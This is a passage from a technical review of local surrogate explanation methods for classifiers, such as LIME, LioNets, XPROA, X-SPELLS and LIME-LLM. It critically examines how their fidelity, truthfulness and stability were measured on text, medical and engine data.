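For hate speech, the input keeps the words in order. One comment reads "or maybe just do not follow [unknown] [unknown] religions from the [unknown] [unknown]", where [unknown] marks a word outside the vocabulary. The program allows for 50 words and represents each by 50 numbers, so the input is a 50 × 50 matrix, which the network compresses to a code of 500 values.

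The decoder outputs probabilities rather than embeddings. For each of the 50 positions, it gives one probability for each of the 500 vocabulary words and one for the unknown-word marker, 25,050 in all. The program takes the most probable word at each position to form an ordered text, which it can convert back to embeddings and pass to the network. These neighbours look more like sentences than the spam neighbours do, despite the decoder's errors. Mollas and colleagues still chart one coefficient per word, so the explanation doesn't distinguish between positions.

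Mollas and colleagues replaced the first marker with "muslims", one of the suggested absent words, and the probability of hate speech rose from about 46% to 62%. Adding "me" instead lowered it by 22.47%, which would bring it to about 24% if they mean percentage points. Inserting "muslims" also removed a marker, but the fall with "me" suggests that this removal did not cause the rise.

The rise to 62% is the network's own output, so it holds even if the surrogate is poor. A reference to Muslims is enough to get this comment flagged. The large effect of "me" also suggests that the network, trained on about 800 comments, relies on words that have little to do with hate. Mollas and colleagues found that "in", "who" and "these" had a strong influence too, and suggest that the designer consider removing such words from the training data.

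The checks are weak evidence for the coefficients. They consist of four insertions in two texts that Mollas and colleagues chose themselves. Random guesses would get the direction of all four effects right one time in 16. A better test would insert every suggested word and an equal number of randomly chosen words into many comments, then compare the effects.

With a vocabulary of only 500 words, the surrogate isn't needed to find influential absent words. Trying every word in the first unknown position would take 500 queries, a quarter of the 2,000 neighbours that Mollas and colleagues recommend as a minimum, and would give exact effects instead of estimates. The surrogate's coefficients would save more work with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but a decoder for that vocabulary would be harder to train.

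### Finding a fault through absent words

Cai and colleagues also fit a linear surrogate to the words of decoded texts, including words absent from the instance. Their method, XPROA, starts from the 20 real texts of the opposite class that are closest to the instance. It interpolates in small steps between pairs of their codes, then from the resulting points towards the code of the instance. The closest opposite-class texts it finds become the starting points for the next round.

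A random forest classed the title "i love this story" as positive, and the most important absent word was "hate". A neural network classed "the desserts were very bland" as negative, and XPROA returned "good" but also the neutral words "sausage" and "rooms".

Cai and colleagues investigated the words "rooms" and "sausage". The network classified "the desserts were very good" as positive with a confidence of 0.91. Replacing "desserts" with "rooms" lowered the confidence to 0.56, and replacing it with "sausage" made the network classify the sentence as negative. Each of the two words occurred fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews. "Rooms" appeared twice as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "sausage" more than four times as often.

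This is also a single example, but a much better one than "teach", because the sentences compared differ in one word, the effects are large, and the training data independently explain them. A developer could add positive reviews that mention sausages and rooms to the training data.

### X-SPELLS

Other methods show the neighbours themselves. Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022) present X-SPELLS in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*. X-SPELLS encodes a short text with a VAE, draws 600 random codes and keeps the 200 closest to the text's code. It then decodes and classifies these 200 and fits a decision tree to their codes.

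X-SPELLS uses the tree only to select examples, because readers can't interpret rules about codes. It takes five neighbours of the same class from the instance's own leaf and five of another class from other leaves. In an illustration by Lampridis and colleagues, the classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate, and the explanation contains "stupid red dog" as a similar case and "lovely brown cat" as a contrasting one. The reader has to work out from these examples that "stupid" made the difference.

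X-SPELLS also lists the most frequent words in each group, but a word's frequency doesn't show how much it influenced the prediction. When Cai and colleagues ran it on "i love this story", "story" was among the most common words in both groups.

The examples are useful only if they resemble the original text, and here the VAEs did poorly. Lampridis and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the TF-IDF vectors of a text and its reconstruction, where 1 means that the two share no words. For a VAE trained only on other texts, the average distance was at least 0.95 on both datasets they tried, and they abandoned it. They continued with two alternatives:

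- A VAE whose training texts included the ones to be explained had average distances from 0.26 to 0.59 across five datasets.
- Optimus, a VAE pre-trained on Wikipedia and then tuned on each dataset, had distances from 0.76 to 0.95.

Optimus doesn't always keep the meaning of a text when it changes the words, although Lampridis and colleagues argue that it does. For a review fragment about hearing George Orwell "turning over", one neighbour it generated was "a charmer from belgium".

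To estimate how useful the examples are without a user study, Lampridis and colleagues gave them to a simple classifier that assigns a text the class of its nearest example. The classifier predicted the black box's decision more accurately with these examples than with randomly chosen training texts. But X-SPELLS selects examples near the instance, so part of this advantage may come from proximity alone. Real training texts close to the instance would be a fairer comparison.

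Random sampling of codes may also partly explain poor examples. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) criticises X-SPELLS and ABELE for neighbourhoods that lack either variety or closeness to the instance. In the dessert example from Cai and colleagues, all five same-class neighbours from a text version of ABELE were identical to the original sentence.

### Language models as generators

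Cai and colleagues found that the quality of XPROA's explanations depends heavily on the autoencoder, and they object to explaining one opaque model with another. Their alternative, XPROB, takes real texts of the opposite class and inserts words from the text being explained where they best fit the surrounding words. Every edit can be inspected, but the method can produce ungrammatical text, such as "the were very excellent desserts".

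Large language models write far more fluent text, but they are a much larger opaque component. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use one to generate neighbours that go beyond the instance's vocabulary and cover all the classes. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that free paraphrasing changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the surrogate can't separate their effects on the prediction.

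LIME-LLM creates each neighbour from its own mask, which marks some words of the instance for replacement. The language model replaces these words and must keep all the others exactly as they are. Half of the 20 neighbours have "neutral" replacements, which should preserve the predicted class, and half have "boundary" replacements, which should reverse it. As in LIME, the surrogate's inputs are ones and zeros that record which words remain.

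Suppose a classifier gives "the movie was bad" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Replacing "bad" with a neutral replacement such as "dull" might give 0.93, and a boundary replacement such as "great" might give 0.05. If only "bad" varies and half the replacements are of each kind, the average probability after replacement is 0.49, so the coefficient of "bad" is 0.95 − 0.49 = 0.46. Neutral replacements alone would give a coefficient of 0.02, and boundary replacements alone 0.90. The coefficient therefore depends on the mix of replacements and on the words the language model generates. "Great" gets no coefficient, so LIME-LLM lacks the coefficients for absent words that LioNets and XPROA provide.

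Twenty neighbours are also very few. For a sentence of 20 or more words, they can't determine all the coefficients without a penalty.

Mihaila and colleagues explained 150 correct predictions by classifiers based on BERT, a pre-trained language network. They took 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the probability that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

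| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (also deletes words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (uses the network's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every dataset, but LIME's scores on HateXplain and CoLA are suspiciously low. Noise from broken sentences should bring a ranking's score towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, better than LIME-LLM. LIME may have been used to explain the wrong class. Its software explains class 1 unless the user specifies another, and in CoLA's usual numbering class 1 is "acceptable". Words that made the classifier reject a sentence would then get negative coefficients. On SST-2, where the classes are balanced, the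 same mistake would produce a score near 0.5, as in the table. Rerunning LIME for the predicted class would show whether this happened. Until then, the reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are poor evidence that fluent neighbours help, and SHAP is the more informative baseline.

LLiMe's result on HateXplain is also hard to interpret, because LLiMe produced valid explanations for only 14% of the posts. Mihaila and colleagues suspect that the language model's safety filters blocked the rest.

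The scores measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. If a classifier had learned to treat "sausages" as evidence for the negative class, a correct explanation would score badly because people would not mark that word. LIME-LLM may have an advantage on these scores, since it preferentially masks words already thought important when it tries to reverse the class. If the language model selects those words, the coefficients partly reflect its selection. Mihaila and colleagues also refined the prompts on separate examples with marked words.

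The scores depend on which language model generates the neighbours. The main results use Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and the same classifiers, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.627 to 0.550 on HateXplain, both below the scores of Integrated Gradients.

With Claude, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, about 23 seconds each, and used an average of 1,806 output tokens. LLiMe took 11 hours. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, on smaller classifiers and different hardware, LIME took about a tenth of a second or less per explanation and XPROA took between 4 and 17 seconds. Twenty-three seconds is acceptable for a moderator reviewing one disputed post, but explaining a million posts one after another would take about nine months.

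## Measuring fidelity to the network's outputs

Fidelity measures compare the surrogate's outputs directly with the network's, to show how well the surrogate imitates the network, which agreement with human annotators doesn't show. They need neither human judgement nor a known correct explanation, which is probably why so many papers on these methods rely on them.

### The measures

Take *m* points, with network outputs f(xᵢ) and surrogate outputs g(xᵢ). The mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are

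$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

The square root of the MSE, called the RMSE, is in the same units as the output. R² compares the MSE with the variance of the network's outputs on the same points:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, one that always returns the average output has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R².

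The error at the instance, |f(x) − g(x)|, uses only one point, so it doesn't depend on how the neighbours are sampled. But a surrogate that returned 0.42 for every patient would explain nothing and still have no error at a patient whose predicted probability is 0.42.

Scores are also too high when researchers compute them on the neighbours used for the fit. Even if the outputs were pure noise, least squares with *p* features and *m* neighbours would have an average R² of p/(m − 1). That is only 0.002 for twelve blood measurements and 5,000 neighbours, but 0.50 for 1,000 vocabulary words and 2,000 neighbours, although a ridge penalty would lower the 0.50.

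### VAE-LIME on a blast furnace

Schockaert and colleagues explained 50 predictions of the temperature of hot metal with LIME and with VAE-LIME. The medians were:

| Measure | LIME | VAE-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 20.28 | 6.79 |
| R² | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Absolute error at the instance (°C) | 0.60 | 0.025 |

The squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 4.5 °C and 2.6 °C, for metal at nearly 1,500 °C. Both surrogates therefore imitate the model quite well, and VAE-LIME does better on all three measures.

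Schockaert and colleagues computed the squared error over the instance and the samples generated for it. The two methods generate different samples, so they apparently scored each surrogate on its own samples. VAE-LIME could then have a smaller error simply because the temperature varied less among its samples.

Dividing the reported MSE by 1 − R² gives a rough estimate of the variance of the outputs. For the one prediction shown in detail, LIME had an MSE of 19.4 and an R² of 0.93, while VAE-LIME had an MSE of 6.1 and an R² of 0.97. These imply standard deviations of about 17 °C for LIME and 14 °C for VAE-LIME. With LIME's R², VAE-LIME's samples would have given an MSE of about 14, so the smaller variation in their outputs explains less than half of the reduction in MSE.

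The rest may come from how the decoder restricts the samples. The furnace data have at least 50 variables, and the surrogate has a coefficient for each. If the decoded samples vary in only a few directions, the surrogate has many more coefficients than it needs for those directions and can use the extra ones to fit curvature. In the earlier example, the surrogate x₁ + 2x₂ fitted the function 3x₁ + x₁² this way, with a perfect R² but the wrong coefficients.

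The two methods share only five of their ten most important variables for the same prediction, although both surrogates have an R² above 0.9. So either at least one list is a poor guide to what the model uses near the instance, or the two neighbourhoods differ so much that the lists describe the model's behaviour in different regions.

VAE-LIME's error at the instance is suspiciously small. A surrogate that is typically wrong by 2.6 °C on its samples would not normally be within 0.025 °C of the network's output at their centre, where a straight line fitted to a curved function tends to miss. This may be because the regression included the instance itself. The method's diagram seems to show this, but the text mentions only the generated samples.

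Only the samples have passed through the decoder, so the instance lies slightly off the surface that they occupy. The samples hardly vary in the direction off that surface, so an unpenalised regression can match the instance by giving that direction a large coefficient. For example, if the fit would otherwise miss the instance by 1 °C and the instance lies 0.01 standardised units off the surface, a coefficient of 100 in that direction would close the gap and barely affect the other errors.

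Very large coefficients are therefore a warning sign. Of the charts for this prediction, one has an axis that runs from about −20 to 10, and the other has an axis that reaches the hundreds. If the variables are standardised, a coefficient of 300 means that a change of one standard deviation moves the prediction by 300 °C. The predictions vary by only about 15 °C, so other large coefficients would have to cancel almost all of that effect, which is possible when variables are correlated. Units can also produce large coefficients, so scale alone isn't conclusive.

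### LioNets on four tasks

In 2021 Mollas and colleagues defined fidelity as 1 minus the mean absolute error, but their results give the error itself:

| Task | LIME, training data | LioNets, training data | LIME, held-out data | LioNets, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 0.0105 | 0.00015 | 0.0130 | 0.00006 |
| Hate speech | 0.0239 | 0.0020 | 0.0260 | 0.0021 |
| Whether a jet engine needs maintenance | 0.0864 | 0.0034 | 0.0651 | 0.0014 |
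| Remaining life of a jet engine | 0.0411 | 0.0126 | 0.0488 | 0.0162 |

On the held-out data, LioNets' error is a third of LIME's for remaining life and about a two-hundredth for spam. The remaining-life errors are probably on a rescaled output, because in the one example Mollas and colleagues describe, the network predicts 25.04 and the surrogate 25.21, a gap ten times the average error in the table.

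The definition allows any set of points, including a local neighbourhood. Mollas and colleagues don't state that they scored both surrogates on the same set. If each was scored on its own neighbours, LioNets had a much easier task. LIME deletes about half the words of a message on average, while most LioNets neighbours can start from a change to one value in a 500-value code. The prediction depends only on that code, so codes close to the original code give predictions close to the original prediction.

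The spam result also shows why a small error can mean little. For the "Congrats" message discussed earlier, a surrogate that always returned the original spam probability would be off by only 0.0012 once "Congrats" was removed. That is less than a tenth of LIME's average error, even though the surrogate ignores every word in the message. Its R² would be zero or lower. Mollas and colleagues name R² as one of their measures but omit it from their results table.

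### How the neighbourhood's width affects the score

R² corrects for the variance of the outputs, but it still depends on how widely the points are spread. Take the function f(x) = x² and explain its value at x = 1 with points drawn uniformly between 1 − r and 1 + r. Writing u for x − 1 gives

$$f = 1 + 2u + u^2, \qquad g = 1 + \tfrac{r^2}{3} + 2u$$

where *g* is the least-squares line. The line captures the variance of 2u, which is 4r²/3, and misses the variance of u², which is 4r⁴/45. So

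$$R^2 = \frac{4r^2/3}{4r^2/3 + 4r^4/45} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2/15}$$

| Half-width r | Slope of the line | MSE | R² | Error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.089 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0000089 | 0.9993 | 0.0033 |

The scores differ between rows, although the function and the explanation stay the same. The explanation is always a slope of 2, which is the true slope at x = 1. A method could move from the first row to the second by sampling more narrowly, and a paper could report this as a large gain in fidelity.

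Scoring both lines on the same points doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the result depends on which points are chosen. Each line has the higher R² on the range used to fit it. On the narrow range (r = 1), the line fitted there has an R² of 0.94, while the line fitted to the wide range has −4.1 because its intercept is too high. On the wide range (r = 3), the line fitted to the narrow range has an R² of 0.25 and the other has 0.63.

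Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs. They compared versions of GLIME that draw neighbours from different distributions, and scored each version within several distances of the instance. Each version had its highest R² at a different distance, usually one larger than the spread of its samples.

They also found that LIME's R² was close to zero at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, because the ridge penalty overwhelmed the neighbours' tiny weights and made the surrogate almost constant. If the network's output had barely changed over these neighbourhoods, the same useless surrogate would have had a very low absolute error.

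Differences in sampling width also make one of the largest reported improvements harder to interpret. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a little noise to the instance to get nearby points. For each point, an adversarial attack finds a small change that reverses the predicted class, and a second attack reverses it again. This gives a pair of points on either side of the network's decision boundary. *ABLE* then fits a logistic regression to these pairs.

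The method was tested on six datasets with three networks each, using four kinds of attack. The average R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, compared with 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME. The best of the four attacks beat all the baselines in 16 of the 18 cases.

Khadka and colleagues evaluated each baseline on points from its own sampling procedure and ABLE on points within 0.2 standardised units of the instance. If LIME used its default settings on the breast cancer data, which have 30 features, its points were on average at least 5.5 units from the instance. It is reassuring that ABLE's R² fell only from 0.908 to 0.890 when the radius grew from 0.2 to 1, but a radius of 1 is still far smaller than the distance to LIME's points.

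The printed formula for R² sums over test instances, but the text describes a separate set of evaluation points for each instance, so it is also unclear how R² was calculated. If the calculation pooled the instances, the variance would include the differences between them. A surrogate that gave every nearby point the network's prediction for the instance itself could then score close to 1, even though it assigned no influence to any feature.

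### Scoring every surrogate on the same points

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, scored LIME, LEMON and their own HF-LIME in the same way. They drew 50,000 points around each instance from a normal distribution cut off at a large radius, and computed the RMSE of each surrogate's probabilities on those points. LEMON fits a linear surrogate, like LIME, but draws its training points directly from the region of interest instead of reweighting distant ones. HF-LIME draws its points as LEMON does but fits a non-linear surrogate.

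Over five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. For the neural network trained on credit data, the errors were:

| Kernel width σ | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
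| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.876 | 0.348 | 0.330 |

This is a much better test than scoring each surrogate on its own samples, but it still favours LEMON and HF-LIME, because they train on samples from the same distribution as the scoring points. LIME always samples with the spread of the training data, which is 1 in standardised units, and the kernel width changes only the weights. At σ = 1, the scoring points have about the same spread as LIME's samples, and LEMON's error across the neural networks for all five datasets is only 18% below LIME's, compared with 52% at σ = 0.1 and 60% at σ = 4.

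At the larger widths, LIME's surrogate has to extrapolate far beyond its samples. Its error of 0.876 is worse than that of a surrogate that always returns 0.5, whose error can never exceed 0.5. The scoring points are also hardly local. On the breast cancer data, with 32 features and the default width of 4.2, a typical scoring point lies 24 standardised units from the instance, where there are no patients.

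These points also don't preserve the correlations between features, which matters for any comparison with autoencoder methods. The surrogate 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ fitted the function 3x₁ perfectly on decoded points along the line x₂ = x₁. On points where the two features vary independently and equally, its R² drops to 0.5, which shows that its coefficients are wrong. But if the network behaves erratically away from the line, the same test gives a surrogate a lower score for not matching the network on inputs that never occur.

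A fair comparison would therefore score each surrogate on its own neighbours, the other method's neighbours and real held-out rows near the instance. If a surrogate scores higher only on its own neighbours, that is weak evidence that it is more faithful to the network. The real rows give neither generator an advantage, though the hospital may have few patients close enough to the instance.

*Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME* (Yasui and Sato, 2025) replaces LIME's sampling with a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder take an extra input such as a class label, and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. On classification tasks, Yasui and Sato found that this improved both local fidelity and the interpretability of the surrogate compared with existing methods. It also did well on stability, resistance to noise and running time, though not as well as methods designed for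 those purposes.

Changing only how the samples are generated is a good design, because a difference in the results can't come from a new kind of surrogate or weighting. But the difference could arise either because the new samples lead to a surrogate that imitates the classifier better near real data, or because they are easier to fit. Scoring the old and new surrogates on the same points would show which explanation is right.

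Li and Liu (2025), in *CO-LIME*, also change LIME's sampling to take account of correlations between features.

### How much of the error comes from linearity

In their survey of LIME's variants, Knab and colleagues distinguish locality problems from fidelity problems. A locality problem arises when the samples don't represent the decision boundary near the instance. A fidelity problem arises when the surrogate doesn't match the model, which can happen because the samples are poor, the surrogate is too simple or the features are unsuitable. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods they covered, and many papers compare a new method only with standard LIME. This often makes it hard to tell which problem a new method has reduced.

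LEMON and HF-LIME allow a cleaner comparison because they draw samples in the same way and differ only in the surrogate. HF-LIME uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which add up hinge functions. A hinge function such as max(0, h − 14) is zero up to a haemoglobin of 14 and rises linearly above that, so the surrogate can have a different slope on each side. MARS can also multiply hinges to represent interactions between features.

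This reduced the error by 32% on average, but the reduction varied by classifier. Averaging Shrestha and colleagues' results for each classifier gives 47% for random forests, 26% for naive Bayes and 23% for neural networks. A random forest's output changes in steps, so a linear surrogate fits it poorly even over a short distance. A network's output usually changes more smoothly. On the credit data, the non-linear surrogate improved on LEMON by only 4% to 11% at every width above 0.1.

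At the largest widths, neither surrogate is accurate. For the network trained on diabetes data, the error at σ = 4 was 0.192 with LEMON and 0.185 with HF-LIME, compared with 0.015 and 0.001 at σ = 0.1. For this network, narrowing the neighbourhood reduces the error far more than replacing the linear model does.

The more accurate surrogate may also give a worse explanation. Shrestha and colleagues take the coefficient of each hinge function as its contribution and combine the contributions for each feature. Suppose the surrogate is

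$$g(h) = \max(0,\, h - 14) + \max(0,\, 14 - h)$$

Both haemoglobin hinges have a coefficient of 1, so adding the coefficients gives haemoglobin an influence of +2. But at the patient's value of 10, the surrogate's slope is −1, because the first hinge is zero there and the second falls as haemoglobin rises. Using the slope at the patient's value would avoid this error.

A decision tree is another alternative to a linear surrogate. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) compares a reimplementation of ALIME that fits a logistic regression with a version that fits a tree. Both versions choose and weight the samples by distance between codes for tabular data, and by similarity between sentence embeddings for film reviews.

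The abstract describes the tree's results on local fidelity as significant, but the linear model matched or beat it on every dataset:

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (best result) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Hepatitis (best result) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Liver disease (best result) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Adult income | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Fidelity here is the share of test instances for which the surrogate and the network predict the same class. This is a weak measure because it ignores the predicted probabilities and whether the two agree on the neighbours. On the income data, about three quarters of the people belong to the lower-income class, so a surrogate that always chose that class would do nearly as well as either model. The hepatitis test set has only about 31 patients.

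The results don't show that a linear surrogate is accurate enough. A decision tree returns a constant within each leaf, so it needs many splits to approximate a steady slope and may fit a smooth network poorly.

People nevertheless guessed labels more accurately from the trees. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh gave evaluators 20 instances from each dataset with their explanations and asked them to guess the labels. With the trees, the evaluators were right 72% of the time on hepatitis and 85% on income, compared with 37% and 51% with the linear coefficients. They did better with the coefficients only on liver disease, where the linear model's lead in fidelity was largest.

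## Testing whether the coefficients are right

A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs and still attribute them to the wrong features. In the earlier blood example, the surrogate fitted every neighbour perfectly but attributed the output mostly to haematocrit, which the network didn't use. Changing one measurement at a time would reveal the error. If haematocrit rises while haemoglobin stays at 10, the surrogate's output falls but the network's doesn't change.

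Researchers have tested coefficients in this way, and also by training networks on data whose classes follow a known rule.

### The Altruist test

*Altruist* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2020) scores an explanation by changing one feature at a time. It queries the model twice for each feature, once with the feature raised and once with it lowered. If the coefficient is positive, the output must rise when the feature is raised and fall when it is lowered. If the coefficient is negative, the output must do the opposite, and if it is zero, the output must stay within 0.01 of its original value both times. A coefficient that passes both checks counts as truthful. The score is the share of untruthful coefficients, so lower is better.

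The step size is the absolute value of a random draw from a normal distribution with the feature's standard deviation. The program clips the new value to the feature's observed range. An average step is 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.2 grams for haemoglobin. For the patient with a haemoglobin of 10, the output falls from 0.42 to 0.26 at 11.2 and rises to 0.64 at 8.8, so haemoglobin's negative coefficient passes the test, while haematocrit's fails. Because the test checks only signs, haemoglobin's coefficient of −0.016 passes even though it is a tenth of the true slope.

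Even an exactly correct slope can fail the test. At a haemoglobin of 13.5, the curve has a slope of −0.02, but a step up of 1.2 crosses the minimum at 14 and raises the output from 0.105 to 0.110. A step down of the same size also raises it, to 0.158, so no coefficient passes, whatever its sign. With random forests, the output changes in jumps, so a small step often has no effect, and any non-zero coefficient then fails. On a dataset of real and forged banknotes, 92% of LIME's coefficients were untruthful for a random forest, compared with 40% for a neural network.

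To check the test itself, Mollas and colleagues applied it to logistic regressions, whose true weights are known. The true weights scored 0% untruthful on all three datasets. LIME's coefficients for the same models scored 50% on the banknotes, 62% on heart disease and 19% on income.

LIME's poor result on the banknotes may be due to how it defines its coefficients. By default, each coefficient compares the instance's quartile of a feature with the other quartiles. If the output rises steadily with the feature, the coefficient is negative for instances in the lower quartiles and positive for those in the upper ones. About half the coefficients would therefore have the opposite sign to the slope, even though each is correct as a comparison between quartiles. If Mollas and colleagues kept the default, their test marked LIME down for defining its coefficients differently.

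In a later paper, *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022) scored random weights as a baseline for real explanations. On sensor, credit and image data, between 47% and 74% of the random weights were untruthful, depending on the dataset and network. LIME did worse than the random weights on all three types of data and better only on medical notes.

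That paper also introduced a tolerance for small changes in the output, which matters most for text. The medical notes averaged 48 words. LIME's explanations had 22.9 untruthful words per note with no tolerance and 4.3 with a tolerance of 0.0001. About four fifths of the failures therefore came from words whose removal changed the probability by less than 0.0001.

The test is more seriously limited for methods that use an autoencoder, because raising haematocrit while haemoglobin stays fixed produces the kind of impossible blood sample that the decoder is supposed to avoid. The test correctly measures the network's response to such a sample, but that response may have little to do with how the network handles samples from real patients. Changing both measurements together would be more realistic, but the test then couldn't distinguish a network that uses haemoglobin from one that uses haematocrit.

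### LioNets' truthfulness by task

In 2021, Mollas and colleagues adapted the test to texts and engine sensors. For a text, the program removes one word at a time, so it checks each word's coefficient once instead of twice. The score excludes the coefficients for absent words, which are one of LioNets' main attractions. For an engine, the program tests the average coefficient of each of the 14 sensors instead of all 700 coefficients, so errors at individual time steps can cancel out.

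They compared LioNets with LIME and with two methods that work backwards through the network and need no neighbours. Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs. The table gives the share of untruthful influences, first on training data and then on held-out data.

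| Task | LIME | LioNets | LRP | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 23.5% / 21.6% | 11.5% / 19.5% | 48.4% / 46.1% | 3.0% / 3.0% |
| Hate speech | 43.9% / 46.3% | 47.9% / 48.5% | 44.7% / 47.5% | not run |
| Whether a jet engine needs maintenance | 34.0% / 36.0% | 33.0% / 34.6% | 36.8% / 36.4% | 19.8% / 26.0% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | 38.9% / 41.2% | 45.8% / 47.2% | 41.3% / 37.6% | 24.9% / 24.3% |

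LioNets had a lower fidelity error than LIME on every task, but on average 35.99% of its influences were untruthful, against 35.67% for LIME. On the remaining-life task, it fitted the network's outputs better than LIME but got more signs wrong. The accompanying text calls LioNets second-best on that task, but it comes last of the four methods in the table.

LioNets' clearest success was on the training messages in the spam dataset. Most of its lead over LIME disappeared on held-out messages, possibly because the decoder reconstructs the messages it was trained on more accurately. The test may have favoured LIME on this dataset. LIME gave non-zero weights to only 7.6 of the 10.7 words in an average message, and a zero weight passes the test whenever removing the word changes the probability by no more than 0.01. Most messages are legitimate and probably have spam probabilities near zero, so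 nearly all the zero weights would pass.

On hate speech, none of the three methods did much better than guessing the signs at random, which would get half of them wrong if every removal changed the output.

Gradient×Input had the lowest share wherever Mollas and colleagues could run it. The test favours this method because a slope is by definition the effect of a very small change to one feature. The method fails mainly where the slope changes within the step. Still, anyone who can run LioNets has access to the network's layers and can usually compute its slopes without training a decoder.

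Mollas and colleagues prefer LioNets partly because their software couldn't apply Gradient×Input to word embeddings, and partly because LioNets can suggest absent words. However, a network that takes TF-IDF values also has a gradient for every absent word. Gradient×Input gives these words a score of zero because their inputs are zero, but the plain gradient would show their slopes.

In the 2022 revision, Mollas and colleagues repeated the experiments and also scored Word Apheresis, the version of LioNets that adds neighbours with one word deleted. Across training and held-out comments, these neighbours reduced the untruthful share on hate speech from about 46% to 29%; LIME's share was 36%. An average comment has about 16 different words, so the reduction came from adding about 16 undecoded neighbours to a neighbourhood that should contain at least 2,000.

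The improvement is real, but the surrogate was fitted to the same single-word removals that the test uses to score it, and it still got more than a quarter of the signs wrong. Reporting the change after each removal directly would take 16 queries and get every sign right, because the test uses those changes as the correct answers. A surrogate is worth fitting only if it offers something beyond that list of changes, such as estimates for combinations of words.

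Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. Gradient×Input's share on held-out spam rose from 3.0% in the 2021 version to 28.9% in the revision, while its share on training messages stayed at 3.0%. LIME's share on the remaining life of engines was 41% in 2021, 29% in the revision and about 82% in *Truthful Meta-Explanations*, which used different networks and a modified test.

### Stability

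To measure stability, Mollas and colleagues find the feature with the smallest coefficient, set it to zero in texts or lower it slightly in engine data, and explain the altered input again. The score is the average absolute difference between the two explanations. On held-out data in 2021, the scores were:

| Task | LIME | LioNets |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 0.00096 | 0.00129 |
| Hate speech | 0.0178 | 0.0338 |
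| Whether a jet engine needs maintenance | 0.0795 | 0.0231 |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | 0.0227 | 0.0177 |

On the engine data, LioNets' explanations changed 71% less than LIME's for maintenance and 22% less for remaining life. On text, they changed 35% more for spam and 90% more for hate speech. The decoder may be the reason, since Mollas and colleagues found sensor readings much easier to decode than word embeddings.

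The score depends on the size of the coefficients. A method that halved all its coefficients would halve its score without becoming more consistent, and one that always returned zeros would score as perfectly stable. Each method also alters its own least important feature, so the two methods may be explaining different inputs. Dividing the difference by the size of the original coefficients would fix the first problem. Explaining the same unaltered input twice would show how much of the instability comes from random sampling.

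### The word-removal checks of 2019

In the first LioNets paper, Mollas and colleagues took one text from each of two datasets and removed a word to which LioNets and LIME had given opposite signs. The paper had no truthfulness score.

The first text was the comment "aliens really, Mexicans are people too", to which the network gave a hate-speech probability of 0.00208. LioNets counted "are" towards hate speech, while LIME counted it against. Removing "are" lowered the probability to 0.00197. The second text was a message that began with "wife" and had a spam probability of 0.00014. LioNets counted "wife" towards spam, and removing it lowered the probability to 0.000095.

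LioNets had the right sign both times, but two random guesses would both be right a quarter of the time. The probabilities also changed by only 0.00011 and 0.000045. Under the 0.001 tolerance that Mollas and colleagues later used in their main comparison, both methods would have passed on both words.

Removing "wife" cut the probability by about a third in relative terms, which isn't negligible. Removing "are" cut it by only 5%, which could be a side effect of rescaling, as with "teach" in the spam message. If the comment's six words have equal values, removing one would raise the other five by almost 10%. A sample of disputed words from many texts, including some near the 50% threshold, would have been much more informative.

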